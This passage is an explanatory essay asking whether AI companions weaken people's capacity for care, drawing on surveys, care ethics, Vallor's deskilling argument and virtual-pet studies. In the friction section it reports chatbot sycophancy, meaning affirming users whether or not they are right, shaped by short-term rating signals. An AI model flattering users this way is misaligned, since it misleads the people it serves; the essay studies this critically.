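# Does removing friction from AI companions weaken users' capacity for care?

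## The argument that easy companions weaken care

An AI companion is a chatbot or robot that people use for company, affection or emotional support. Some companies sell products for this purpose. Replika gives each user a virtual friend or partner, and Character.AI hosts many characters, including fictional figures, mentors, therapists and lovers. Other people use general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in the same way. For that reason, Linthicum (2026) calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category" in *AI Companions*, a report on a workshop that Stanford University held with the AI developer Anthropic. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) instead says that a system takes on a companion's role when people form ties with it like those they have with relatives, friends and romantic partners.

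AI companions are easy company because they are available at any hour, need nothing and seldom disagree. Some psychologists and philosophers suspect that people who get used to this will become worse at caring for one another, where care means noticing what another person needs, responding to it well, and continuing to do so when it is inconvenient. Others think the same products offer some relief from loneliness and a safe place to practise social skills. Linthicum treats the net effect as an open empirical question.

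### Who uses AI companions

How many people this concerns depends heavily on the definition. In February 2026 Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center, and about half said they use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults use a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), the figure for support is twice as high among adults under 30.

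Elon University's May 2026 survey, *The Rise of AI Companions*, gives a much larger number. It counts 27% of American adult internet users as companion users, but it includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes. Two thirds of these users had used one to amuse themselves. Only 20% had turned to AI when they felt lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. The 20% who turned to AI when lonely make up a little over 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship.

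Surveys of teenagers show the same spread. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reported the best-known result in 2025, and CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* gives the breakdown: 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had interacted with a companion, 52% did so a few times a month or more, and 13% did so daily. Yet Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026) reports that when Pew asked teenagers what they use AI for, 16% named casual conversation and 12% named emotional support or advice. The safest reading is that a small minority of people rely on AI for company, that many more have tried it, and that young people do so most.

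### Four kinds of friction

Friction here means the effort, waiting, disagreement, disappointment and demands that come with dealing with another person. An AI companion can remove the effort of reaching someone, the other person's needs, disagreement, and consequences for bad behaviour.

Suppose Ruth's friend Owen has cancelled dinner for the third time and Ruth wants to complain about him. She can ring another friend, Helen, or open a chatbot. Helen may not pick up, or she may be putting a child to bed and ask Ruth to try tomorrow. Ruth therefore has to choose her moment and risk a refusal, which is the effort of access. The chatbot spares her that effort because it answers within seconds, even at two in the morning.

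Ten minutes into the call, Helen mentions that her mother is in hospital. As a friend, Ruth should stop talking about Owen and listen. The chatbot can't interrupt the conversation in this way, because it has no family or troubles of its own. Robert Mahari, a Stanford researcher who has analysed logs of ChatGPT conversations, called this "a relationship that consists only of receiving" in Mashable's *Everything you need to know about AI companions* (2025).

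Helen also knows Owen. She may point out that he has just lost his job, or that Ruth herself cancelled twice in the spring. The chatbot has only Ruth's account to go on, and chatbots tend towards sycophancy, affirming what users think and do whether or not they are right. The difference is one of degree, since chatbots do sometimes contradict people. One respondent in the Elon survey said of a chatbot: "It might disagree but AI is endlessly patient and always polite." Still, 35% of the companion users in that survey said their bot at times agrees with them too much.

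The last difference is in the consequences of inconsiderate behaviour. If Ruth snaps at Helen, or rings every night for a month without asking after Helen's mother, Helen will cool towards her, and Ruth will have to apologise or lose a friend. If she treats the chatbot the same way, it will greet her the next morning exactly as before.

Kim (2026), in *AI Companions and the Cost of Human Connection*, gives a similar list of what relational AI can remove: waiting, disagreement, refusal and accountability. The list omits the other person's needs, which bear most directly on care because one cannot practise meeting needs with something that has none. People can also lose tolerance for one kind of friction but not another. Someone could lose all patience with unanswered calls and remain a devoted nurse to a sick parent. So a study showing that people dislike waiting, or prefer a chatbot that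 agrees with them, does not by itself show that they neglect anyone.

AI companions create little friction partly because of how developers train them. Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers steer chatbots largely by short-term signals, such as users' ratings of a conversation or their choice between two answers. These signals immediately reflect comfort and validation, but not how a conversation affects the user's friendships over the following year. The researchers add that training is only one of several causes of the harms they discuss.

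### From artificial pets to "frictionless AI"

The worry predates chatbots, and its early form concerned machines that demanded a great deal. *Artificial Pets*, an encyclopedia entry by Donath from the early 2000s, described toys such as the Tamagotchi, a key-chain creature that its owner had to feed and entertain. Some people thought the toys taught children to nurture, or at least to practise responsibility where mistakes were harmless. Critics replied that the toys wasted empathy on commercial objects, and that letting a child neglect a pseudo-animal to the point of simulated death, without moral repercussions, erodes responsibility. In terms of the four kinds of friction, the pets had needs, but ignoring those needs had no real consequences. Some proponents already hoped for an easier companion that would give old people the comfort of a pet without the work.

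With chatbots, the question shifted from whether people could neglect a companion without consequences to what happens when the companion has no needs. In 2024, *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* suggested that people might use social AI as a tool to build relational skills, or might let it replace human relationships if the same benefits proved too hard to get from real people. In the same year, a philosophical overview, *Ethics at the frontier of human-AI relationships*, listed deskilling, the loss of skills through lack of practice, among its keywords. Gibbons Institute's *AI Companions* states the moral form of the worry most directly: too much time with beings that have no needs, wants or plans can train people to neglect those of the humans they meet.

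Malfacini (2025), in *The impacts of companion AI on human relationships*, divides the possible effects into risks and benefits and adds design considerations. Denton and colleagues cite it for the benefits of social advice and practice in social skills, and also for the risk that users will tolerate less friction from humans. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, cite it for the risk that users' expectations will change, so that after long experience of a partner who is always available, the give and take of human relationships may come to seem effortful or unrewarding. These risks differ, because someone can find a difficult friend hard to bear without thinking that a good friend would not be difficult. Both risks and the benefit of practice assume that what people do with a machine affects how they deal with humans. Anyone who expects rehearsal with a chatbot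 to improve a real conversation therefore has little reason to dismiss the possibility that other habits carry over too.

Three psychologists, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, made the fullest case for friction in *Against frictionless AI* (February 2026). They define friction as "the experience of difficulty during goal pursuit", often accompanied by frustration and corrective feedback. They begin with intellectual work. People who struggle to recall and reorganise information understand and remember it better. People also value what they have worked hard on, and demand as much money for their own mediocre prose as for more polished prose from an AI. The benefit of friction follows an inverted U, rising as a task gets harder and falling once the difficulty overwhelms the person. The psychologists welcome AI that removes overwhelming difficulty, but warn that it could remove the moderate struggle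 too.

The inverted U predicts that an easier companion will have opposite effects on different people. A man so anxious that he never speaks to colleagues sits on the far right of the curve, and an easier partner to talk to may move him towards the peak. A sociable teenager near the peak can only lose by the same change. But nobody has located the peak for friendship. The research that Zohar and colleagues cite for the curve concerns effort and the sense of meaning, and they extend it to relationships by analogy.

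They accept that severe loneliness is very harmful and carries a higher risk of heart disease, dementia and early death. But they argue that loneliness is also a biological signal, like hunger or pain, that a person's connections need attention. It prompts people to write to a friend they have not seen for months or to accept an invitation they would normally decline. They also say that loneliness makes people work harder at their existing relationships, managing their emotions more carefully around others and growing more curious about them. An AI companion may ease the discomfort and so remove the signal. That could do harm, as when a painkiller leads a runner to ignore an injury, or it could help, as when one lets a patient get out of bed and start to walk. Someone whom loneliness has made withdrawn and wary might need some relief before calling anybody.

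Zohar and colleagues raise the objection that their argument may be too broad, since washing machines, power steering and spellcheckers also remove effort, and hardly anyone wants it back. They reply that AI takes over intellectual and creative work, while earlier machines took over physical or clerical work. They add that AI removes friction to an extreme degree. A washing machine removes tedium that taught its owner nothing, but a chatbot also removes the difficulty from which people learn.

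The first reply does not easily apply to companions, because they take over neither kind of work. The second does, but only if one can tell the tedious friction in a friendship from the valuable friction. Waiting three days for a text message seems tedious in much the same way as laundry, while hearing from Helen that one has been unfair to Owen seems valuable. The argument is therefore stronger for some of the four kinds of friction than for others, and probably weakest for the effort of access.

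They also make exceptions. A companion can be a real comfort to an 85-year-old widow without family or friends, someone housebound by disability, or a person in cognitive decline, and they think it would be cruel to withhold it. Such people lose little if nobody corrects them, whereas an adolescent still learning to make friends loses more. The risk is therefore greatest for the young, who are also the most likely to go to chatbots for support. However, the paper is a commentary with no experiment of its own, and none of the studies it cites follows companion users to see whether they treat other people worse.

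*In defense of social friction* (2026), a comment published in *Science* in March, discusses how sycophantic AI distorts social judgments and behaviour. Most recently, in November 2026, Denton and colleagues argued that affirmation without "reciprocal demands, disagreement, and compromise" may leave users fewer chances to exercise core social skills. They added that norms of reciprocity could weaken across society if many people come to prefer one-sided company.

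### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Companions remove friction that human relationships contain.
2. Meeting that friction builds or maintains the capacity for care.
3. Companion use replaces that practice, or changes what people expect of others.
4. The change shows in how people treat one another.

The conclusion that easy companions weaken care depends on all four premises. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

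Few people dispute that AI companions remove friction, though they do disagree about how often chatbots challenge their users. The claim that friction builds care is about human development, and writers on the subject often assert it without much argument. *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness*, a review on adolescents, holds that young people can learn to take another's perspective and resolve conflicts only through disagreement, disappointment and mutual accommodation. This seems too strong, since children presumably also learn care from receiving it, and a home full of quarrels does not reliably produce considerate adults. For adults, the premise has to be that friction maintains a capacity they already have.

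The third premise could be true in two ways. One is displacement, where the hour or the secret that Ruth gives to the chatbot no longer goes to Helen. The other is a change in expectations, where Ruth still rings Helen as often but finds her tiresome. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, found some signs of displacement. One participant said that talking to her companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. The study also raises the possibility that compromise and mutual care will come to feel less worthwhile. However, 59% of companion users in the Elon survey would rather talk with friends and family than with AI, and only 11% preferred AI. Companion use may also just add to a social life in which siblings, colleagues and neighbours supply as much friction as before.

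Direct evidence for the fourth premise would show how people behave, such as whether they listen, help, apologise and turn up. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), another interview study, comes closest to asserting the premise outright. It reports that in the worst cases, intimacy with an AI made users more self-centred and eroded their capacity for real-world caregiving. It also holds that these outcomes are not inevitable, and that the same mechanism brought other users therapeutic benefit. Interviews can show that such changes happen to some people, but not how often, or whether the same people would have changed in the same way without the AI. The Pew survey suggests a less dramatic effect, since the most common answer among US adults was that chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships. But this is weak evidence, because about half of them use no chatbots, and people are not the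 best judges of how considerate they are.

People who make this argument often also claim that designers should keep some demands on the user in AI systems, or some pushback, meaning disagreement, refusal and limit-setting. This claim does not follow from the four premises and needs its own evidence. Even if companions weaken care, artificial friction might not restore it, because responding to a demand that a company has scripted may give no real practice in meeting needs. The design claim could also be right if the argument is wrong. For example, an assistant that tells Ruth she has been unfair to Owen may be giving good advice, whether or not years of flattery would have harmed her character.

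### How to read the studies

Researchers often express the difference between two groups as an effect size, written d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If companion users average 4.8 on a seven-point empathy scale, non-users average 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. With bell-shaped scores, a d of 0.2 means that the average person in the higher group outscores about 58% of the lower group, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. With a d of 0.8, the figure is 79%. Effect size differs from statistical significance, which concerns whether chance alone could easily produce a difference as big as the one observed. In a large enough sample, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant.

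It is also unclear whether the companion caused the difference. *A new industry of AI companions is emerging* mentions a study in which heavier daily users of ChatGPT were lonelier, and notes that this doesn't show whether the use led to the loneliness or the reverse. Something else, such as a recent divorce, might also have caused both. Following people over time only partly solves this problem. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those more engaged with chatbots spent less time with other people in person. But the researchers measured time with people only in that survey, so users may have withdrawn because of the chatbot or turned to it because they had nobody to see.

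A randomised trial deals with this by assigning the companion at random. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in loneliness, temperament, recent divorces and everything else, including things no one measured. If they differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the companion is the likely cause. But trials are limited by time. The argument concerns habits that people form over years, some of them in adolescence, and researchers can't assign a thirteen-year-old to use a chatbot for five years. A trial that finds no change after a month is evidence against a fast effect, but it provides little evidence about a slow one.

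## What a capacity for care is

The capacity for care includes the ability and the willingness to meet another person's needs, and people can have it without using it. A retired nurse who lives alone may look after nobody for a year and still know what to do when a neighbour falls on the stairs. So the second premise of the argument, that meeting friction builds or maintains the capacity for care, concerns what people could and would do as well as what they are doing now. A trial can detect a loss of care only if its researchers measure care, and people easily mistake warmth, good manners or enjoyment of company for care.

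### Noddings and Tronto on caring

The closest study of caring comes from care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from relationships between particular people. One of its founders, the American philosopher Nel Noddings, wrote in *Caring in education* that the carer first pays a receptive kind of attention, which she called engrossment. The carer takes in what the other person feels and is trying to express, rather than merely measuring that person against an ideal. Next comes motivational displacement, in which the carer's energy begins to flow towards the other's needs and wants ahead of the carer's own. The other person completes the relation by acknowledging the care, which can be as simple as a baby's smile.

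Noddings adds that carers need not approve of what the other person wants, and may try to lead that person to better values. Helen can tell Ruth that she has been unfair to Owen and still be caring for her, as long as Helen has understood how hurt Ruth is.

Philosophers dispute whether care requires acknowledgement from the person receiving it. If it does, a daughter who nurses her unconscious father is not caring for him, which seems wrong. One answer is that care comes in degrees and acknowledgement makes it more complete. Acknowledgement is also useful in practice, because carers can learn from it whether their help was any good.

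The political theorist Joan Tronto breaks care into stages and pairs each with a virtue. "Caring about" means noticing a need, and takes attentiveness. "Caring for" means accepting that one should do something about it, and takes responsibility. "Care-giving" is the work itself, and takes competence. "Care-receiving" is the other person's response to the care, and takes responsiveness to tell whether the care met the need. Tronto later added "caring with", the fair sharing of care among citizens, which depends on trust and solidarity.

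Suppose Helen sounds distracted on the phone. Ruth notices, asks what is wrong, and learns that Helen's mother is in hospital. Ruth decides that helping is partly her responsibility, so she cooks a meal and takes it round. When she sees that Helen has a full fridge but no way of getting to the hospital in the evenings, she offers a lift instead. Talking to a chatbot about Owen for an hour requires none of these steps.

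Practising each stage of care may train the virtue that goes with it. Utne Reader's *The Deeply Political Act of Caring* gives the examples of women's shelter workers, who are more likely to spot victims of abuse elsewhere, and schoolteachers, who ask by second nature who will join the cleanup committee. These examples are plausible, but attentive people may also be more likely to take such jobs. The examples also suggest that the training is fairly specific, so a shelter worker who sees the signs of abuse at once could easily miss that her own father is going deaf.

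### Skill, motivation and expectation

People can fail at the same stage of care for different reasons. Suppose Ruth has talked mostly to an AI companion for two years, and she lets her friend Helen down while Helen's mother is in hospital. Ruth may have lost skill, so that she no longer hears the strain in Helen's voice, or hears it but says something clumsy and can't repair the quarrel that follows. She may have lost motivation, so that she knows Helen wants company at the hospital but won't give up her evening. Or her expectations may have shifted, so that three calls in a week now seem more than a friend should ask.

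Skill fades without practice, so the danger is that time with a chatbot replaces time spent caring for people. Expectations change by comparison, so they could shift even if the user cares for people as much as before. Motivation depends partly on the other two, since people are less keen to do what they do badly or think unfair. It also depends on how much Ruth loves Helen, which a chatbot may not affect.

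Expectations probably change fastest and recover fastest. Someone who comes home after a month in a hotel may resent the washing-up for a few days, but has not forgotten how to do it. If care works the same way, a month-long trial is more likely to detect a shift in expectations than a decline in skills built over thirty years. Such a shift would also be less alarming, because it would be easier to reverse.

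### How researchers measure care and its neighbours

Empathy, politeness and sociability often accompany care, but each can exist without it. A swindler may read feelings accurately in order to exploit them. A receptionist can be charming to visitors and forget them at once. A friend who hosts every party may stay away when somebody falls ill. Care can also exist without sociability, as when a gruff man who dislikes company sits up all night with a dying neighbour. Most studies of AI companions and other social machines measure one of these related traits rather than care itself, because questionnaires can measure them cheaply and quickly.

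| Trait | Typical questions | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Do you feel for people in trouble? Can you see their point of view? | Naming the emotion in a face or a story |
| Politeness | Do parents or teachers find the child well mannered? | Saying please, thanking people, waiting one's turn |
| Sociability | Do you enjoy company? How many friends do you have? | Hours spent with other people |
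| Skill in care | Does a friend or partner find your support helpful? | Reading another's signals and answering them well |
| Motivation to care | How much would you give up to help this person? | Helping when it is costly and easy to refuse |
| Expectation of effort | How much help or compromise may a friend ask for? | Persisting with a difficult conversation or giving up on it |

Even a good empathy questionnaire covers only part of what care requires. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which the psychologist Mark Davis published in 1980, has 28 statements in four groups, covering concern for others, taking their perspective, distress in emergencies, and imagining oneself into the characters of novels and films. Concern and perspective-taking plausibly help a carer, but someone who panics at the sight of blood can score high on distress and be unable to help at an accident. Noddings was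 wary of the word "empathy". *Nel Noddings, the ethics of care and education* explains that she preferred "sympathy", in the sense of feeling with someone.

Some measures come closer to capturing care. The developmental psychologist Mary Ainsworth had observers rate how well mothers noticed their babies' signals, interpreted them, and responded promptly and suitably. Together, these abilities nearly define skill in care. To measure motivation, Judson Mills, Margaret Clark and colleagues devised a questionnaire that asks, among other things, how much someone would sacrifice to meet a particular person's need. But it records only what people say they would do, and they may overestimate themselves.

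Watching what people do avoids that problem, but a single act of help reflects circumstances as well as capacity. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in the greatest hurry. Hurrying presumably changed the students' behavior without changing their capacity for care, so a fair test of companions has to put users and non-users in the same situation. A companion that takes up two hours a day could also reduce how much people help simply by leaving them short of time.

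### Vallor's argument about moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has made the most influential case that technology can damage people's capacity for care by leaving them with less practice. She began with carebots, robots that assist or replace people who look after the old, the young, the sick or the disabled. In *Carebots and Caregivers*, Vallor (2011) argued that most ethical debate had focused on how these robots would affect the people receiving care, and had neglected the moral goods that caregivers gain only by giving care themselves. If she is right, a family could lose those goods even if a robot looked after the patient perfectly.

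*Rituals and Machines* (2019) sets out the model behind Vallor's argument, in which virtues resemble practical skills such as chess or nursing. People acquire them through repeated practice, under suitable conditions and with feedback. Besides knowing what a patient requires, a nurse needs to know how to provide it in a way that comforts that patient, and she can learn this only from patients.

A technology can therefore cause moral deskilling if it removes either the practice or the feedback. Robot caregivers might leave people with fewer chances to look after anyone. If the robots became as effective or as welcome as human carers, they could also make caregiving skills seem not worth learning.

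Vallor (2015) does not think this outcome is inevitable. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, she compares it with factory automation, which devalued the knowledge of machinists and artisans but also created demand for new skills in engineering and offices. A robot that lifts heavy patients might protect a nurse's back and leave her more time to talk to them. But Vallor warns that market and cultural forces do not currently favour the better outcomes.

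The argument needs some adjustment for AI companions, because a carebot relieves someone of giving care, whereas a companion mostly replaces the person who would have cared for its user. When Ruth complains to a chatbot about Owen, she hands over no duty of her own. Helen, who would have listened to her, immediately loses practice. Ruth loses practice less directly, because if she had rung Helen she would have heard about Helen's mother. But she loses it only if she would otherwise have rung and has few other people to look after. Someone who teaches infants all day still gets enough practice, even if she spends the evening with a chatbot.

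*Rituals and Machines* also questions the skill model, drawing on the philosopher Nancy Snow's distinction between three accounts of how people acquire virtue. The skill model requires conscious effort. The "folk" account treats virtue as a by-product of trying to fill a role well, as when someone who wants to be a good teacher becomes fair and patient. The Confucian account holds that virtue comes from immersion in shared rituals that prescribe how to treat a guest or an ageing parent. The article favours the Confucian account, partly because, under the skill model, blame tends to fall on individuals for choosing the wrong technology, as though they chose freely and alone.

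These accounts give different reasons to worry about companions. If care comes from roles, the effect of companions depends largely on whether users go on being parents, colleagues and friends. If it comes from ritual, a lonely person's use of a chatbot matters less than whether the people around them still expect one another to visit the sick. The skill account gives the most support to the second premise, but even on this account care develops through practice and feedback, so friction matters only when it provides them.

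### Whether effort generates care

Hartford and Stein (2024), in *The Machine Speaks*, argue that making an effort for somebody reveals care and may also generate it. Their example is a husband who looks after his wife through a long illness. His devotion shows how much he loves her, and may also deepen that love. They contrast this with birthday greetings on Facebook, where remembering the date stopped meaning much once the site reminded everyone of it.

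Hartford and Stein write mainly about people who let AI compose their messages, and they remain neutral about the value of talking to chatbots. Their argument applies to AI companions only through their general claim that effort generates care. The psychologist Alison Gopnik similarly argues that looking after someone triggers biochemical changes that bring feelings of love and attachment. In *Care Is a Relationship*, the political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter (2023) calls this claim important but thinks the research is too new to establish causation.

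The husband's case cannot establish it either. Men who love their wives less may leave more of the nursing to others, so the husbands who nurse devotedly would be the more loving ones even if nursing changed nobody. Long illness also makes some carers resentful. And the husband's effort is for his wife, whereas Ruth does nothing for Helen by trying her number four times before getting through.

Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) argue in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that sacrificing for a partner in a close human relationship can bring positive emotions and improve the relationship. Chatbots make only superficial requests and have no tangible needs, so their users have little opportunity to make such sacrifices. On this view, users lack someone to do things for, and making a chatbot slow or quarrelsome would not change that.

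### Three hard cases

Parents of a baby who screams all night probably don't become better carers than parents of a baby who sleeps. An easy baby still needs feeding, changing, holding and watching, so its parents get plenty of practice. They may come to expect little difficulty, though, and be more shocked by a second child with colic than parents whose first baby was difficult. The case suggests that needs matter more than difficulty in building care. If so, AI companions build it less well than easy babies do, because they have no needs at all.

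A person whose relationships have been abusive has met more friction than most, including constant demands, anger and unpredictable moods. Such a person may become very good at reading faces, but they do it to stay safe, whereas the attention Noddings describes is directed at what the other person feels and wants. They may also come to think it normal to do all the accommodating. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* reports that some critics fault care ethics on related grounds, calling it a kind of slave morality. For someone leaving an abusive partner, a lower tolerance for demands would be an improvement, and a reliably civil companion might help to bring it about. So if a study finds that companion users are less willing to put up with difficult people, it would also have to show what they refuse to put up with before concluding that they care less.

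The third case is a work of fiction, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Chiang, 2010), about digients, software creatures that people raise as pets and teach to talk. In the story, digients have feelings and needs, but their owners can suspend them at any time or restore them to an earlier state. Digients become demanding as they grow up, and most owners suspend them. One owner keeps resetting a naughty digient to a time when it was sweet. Ana, a former zookeeper who trains digients, warns that this means spending months on a creature that never gets older.

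Her colleague Derek faces the same choice when his two digients quarrel and beg him to restore them to how they were the week before. He refuses because he wants them to forgive each other. Later, a company offers to alter digients so that they love their buyers. Ana objects that this is "not a real relationship" because customers would never have to accommodate a digient's preferences. She comes to believe that "loving someone means making sacrifices for them."

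The plot only partly supports the second premise. Ana took the job reluctantly, and her attachment to a digient called Jax grew over years of daily work, much as Hartford and Stein would predict. But the other trainers did the same work, and when the company closed, most of them declined to adopt a digient because it would have felt like doing their job without pay. Most customers simply switched their digients off when they became difficult. Demands seem to build care only in someone who already has a reason to stay. Chiang suggests in an interview with Erickson, *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (2025), that nobody will put twenty years of effort into raising a person without being emotionally involved with them.

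The story also shows how researchers could mistake praise-seeking for care. A digient called Natasha hugs a playmate who has fallen over, and her owner praises her. She then pushes another digient over, hugs him, and looks round for more praise. A researcher who measured care by counting hugs would have recorded both hugs as acts of care.

Together, the cases support a narrower premise than the original. People probably maintain their capacity for care by meeting the needs of others they have some reason not to abandon, and finding out whether their help worked. Conflict and inconvenience often come with this, but they do not produce care by themselves.

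### Identification, exhaustion and being cared for

Slaughter argues that care rests more on identity than on reciprocity. Parents do not feed a baby as part of a bargain. Instead, their sense of self expands to include the child's interests. She describes a spectrum from reciprocity through mutuality and solidarity to identity, along which people become less separate. If care belongs near the identity end, it may not matter much that an AI companion never asks for care in return, which would weaken the argument that companions do harm because they lack reciprocity.

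But the narrower premise requires only that the other person has needs, and a baby has many even though it gives nothing back. An AI companion gives constantly and needs nothing. Identification also requires someone distinct from oneself. Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, says that carers recognise that their goals differ from the other person's, or even conflict with them, and help anyway. Slaughter doubts that this describes true identity, but notes that a single self also has competing interests. On either view, a chatbot that mostly reflects its user's opinions offers little for the self to expand towards. Slaughter's point is also truer of parents than of friends. In Yeh's *An Interview with Ted Chiang*, Chiang says that what parents owe their children is nothing like what children owe their parents, whereas most other relationships are much more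 equal. Ruth and Helen are equals, and if one of them did all the listening for years, the friendship would probably not last.

Another objection is that demands can wear care out. Nurses and home aides often describe their relationships with patients as the best part of the job, and say chaotic shifts and lack of support stop them from caring well. This fits the inverted U that Zohar and colleagues describe for effort in general, and it suggests a possible use for AI companions. If a chatbot takes some of a depressed friend's calls at two in the morning, Helen may have more patience at breakfast. Vallor makes a similar argument for robots that lift patients. The benefit depends on the carer returning to the person afterwards, because permanent relief would remove the practice of caring along with the strain.

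Finally, people may learn to care by being well cared for. Noddings's scheme of moral education includes modelling, in which teachers show pupils what care is by caring for them, alongside dialogue, practice and confirmation of the pupil's better self. *The caring relation in teaching* (Noddings, 2012) lists listening and reflective response among the central elements of a caring relation, and a chatbot can at least imitate both. A teenager whom nobody at home listens to might learn from a chatbot what patient attention sounds like. Hartford and Stein doubt that people will pick up empathy from machines, any more than they learn to spell from a spellchecker. Their comparison fits an AI that writes people's messages for them better than it fits a chatbot whose users still have to find their own words. But a child whose tired father gets up at three in the morning also learns that people care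 for one another even when they would rather sleep, which a machine that never sleeps cannot teach by example. Noddings also treats practice as separate from modelling, and a teenager who confides in a chatbot gets no practice in caring from it, though they may get some from looking after a younger brother.

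## What virtual pets and robot dogs show

Chatbots have no needs, but for decades makers of artificial pets have programmed their products to display hunger, loneliness or hurt. These simulated needs offer a way to examine the premise that people build the capacity for care by meeting needs. If the premise extends to simulated needs, a child who feeds a virtual puppy might gain something even though no animal is hungry, and a pet with fewer simulated needs should do less good.

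### What a Tamagotchi demands

In 1996 the Japanese company Bandai launched the Tamagotchi, a small plastic egg with a screen on which a creature hatched. Its owner had to feed it and play with it to fill rows of empty hearts, clean up its mess, and nurse it when it fell ill. Turkle (2007) recalls in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* that the creature died without constant care, so parents took over during school hours and beeping Tamagotchis became background noise at business meetings.

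Caring for the toy gives uneven practice in Tronto's stages of care. The toy beeps, so its owner needs little attentiveness. The hearts show at once whether a meal has helped, so the owner never has to discover, as Ruth did when she saw Helen's full fridge, that it was the wrong kind of help. Competence means pressing the right button. The owner mainly practices responsibility, because they have to respond at inconvenient times and keep doing so for days.

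Designers later softened the consequences of neglect. *Purr-ogrammed love* (Dodd, Fowler and Lottridge, 2025), a review of 45 texts on virtual pets, describes how the Tamagotchi's death scene changed. Early versions showed a gravestone and a ghost, while later ones showed a creature with a halo, or one that vanished among the stars in a "return to space". Nintendo's 2005 handheld game Nintendogs features a realistic puppy that gets hungry and thirsty. But the puppy will not die, as Lawson and Chesney point out in *The Impact of Owner Age on Companionship with Virtual Pets*. It does not fall ill either, and a neglectful owner only wins fewer dog contests and less prize money. Sony's robot dog AIBO, on sale from 1999, needed no food, and its owner could leave it in a closet while away skiing.

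Some owners grieved when their Tamagotchis died and mourned them on memorial websites. But Dodd and colleagues note that people grieve only while the pet still interests them, and that a bored owner may not notice the death. They also cite the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's observation that some children bullied another child by overfeeding that child's Tamagotchi until it died. To do this, the bullies had to understand that the owner was attached to the pet.

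### Why machines that ask for nurture win attachment

Turkle, who has studied people with such machines since 1997, concludes that nurturance is their "killer app", the feature that beats all competitors. People who care for a digital creature become attached to it, and some begin to want it to care about them in return.

Turkle's clearest example is the Furby, a furry talking toy from 1998 that appears to learn English from its owner. She gave Furbies to 30 elementary school children to take home. When the toys began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured". They felt they had been successful parents and would not trade in a sick baby. Children often love a particular toy, but these children also treated the Furby as an individual whose troubles were theirs to deal with, which is close to what Tronto means by responsibility.

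Showing children how a robot worked did little to weaken their response to it. In 2001 Turkle and her colleagues introduced 30 children aged 5 to 13 to Cog, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One of its arms happened to be broken, and the children tried to make it comfortable and offered to sing and dance to cheer it up. Cog's main developer then spent half an hour showing each child how the robot tracked eyes and imitated movement, and finished by displaying its instructions as they scrolled up a screen. Within minutes the children were again competing for its attention.

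In *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, demands seemed to build care only in people who already had a reason to stay. Turkle's fieldwork suggests that a request for help can itself be a reason, at least for a while. It does not show how long the attachment lasts or whether the children became more helpful to a younger sister.

Caring for something is also only one way to become attached to it. Turkle remarked, according to MIT News, that with such toys we take care of the computer instead of the computer taking care of us. Chatbot companions mostly take care of the user, and people grow attached to them too. A company can therefore win users' affection without giving them anything to look after.

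Age also seems to matter. Lawson and Chesney surveyed 83 owners of Nintendogs and 40 owners of AIBO, using a questionnaire designed for real pets. Its 11 statements include "My pet makes me feel needed", and the top score is 44. Owners aged 16 or under averaged 34.6, against 30.0 for older owners. However, the Nintendogs owners were much younger on average than the AIBO owners, so the gap may partly reflect the type of pet. The researchers also recruited through online forums, which attract enthusiasts.

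### Tsai's Nintendogs study

Some manufacturers have claimed that virtual pets teach users how to care for a pet. A producer at Ubisoft, which publishes the Petz games, said that players learn how best to look after their pet and that this "translates to its use in the real world". Lawson and Chesney, who quote the producer, found only anecdotal support for such claims.

In a doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Interacting With a Computer-Simulated Virtual Pet Dog*, Tsai (2008) tested a similar idea on 51 children in grades 4 and 5 at a working-class school in British Columbia. Thirty-six of them answered two questionnaires, answered them again three weeks later, then took the video game Nintendogs home for three weeks and answered them a third time. The other 15, a pilot group, answered them only twice, just before and just after their weeks with the game. One questionnaire measured empathy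 with 22 yes-or-no items, such as whether seeing a girl with nobody to play with makes the child sad. In the other, the children agreed or disagreed with 36 statements about the humane treatment of animals.

These are the average scores of the 36 children who took all three tests:

| Questionnaire | At the start | After three weeks without the game | After three weeks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (0 to 22) | 13.8 | 14.0 | 16.4 |
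| Humane attitudes (36 to 180) | 121.3 | 121.4 | 129.4 |

Scores barely moved in the first three weeks, so practice answering the questions probably does not explain the later rise. Among all 51 children, empathy rose by 1.9 points and humane attitudes by 6.7 during the weeks with the game. Each gain is about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized change.

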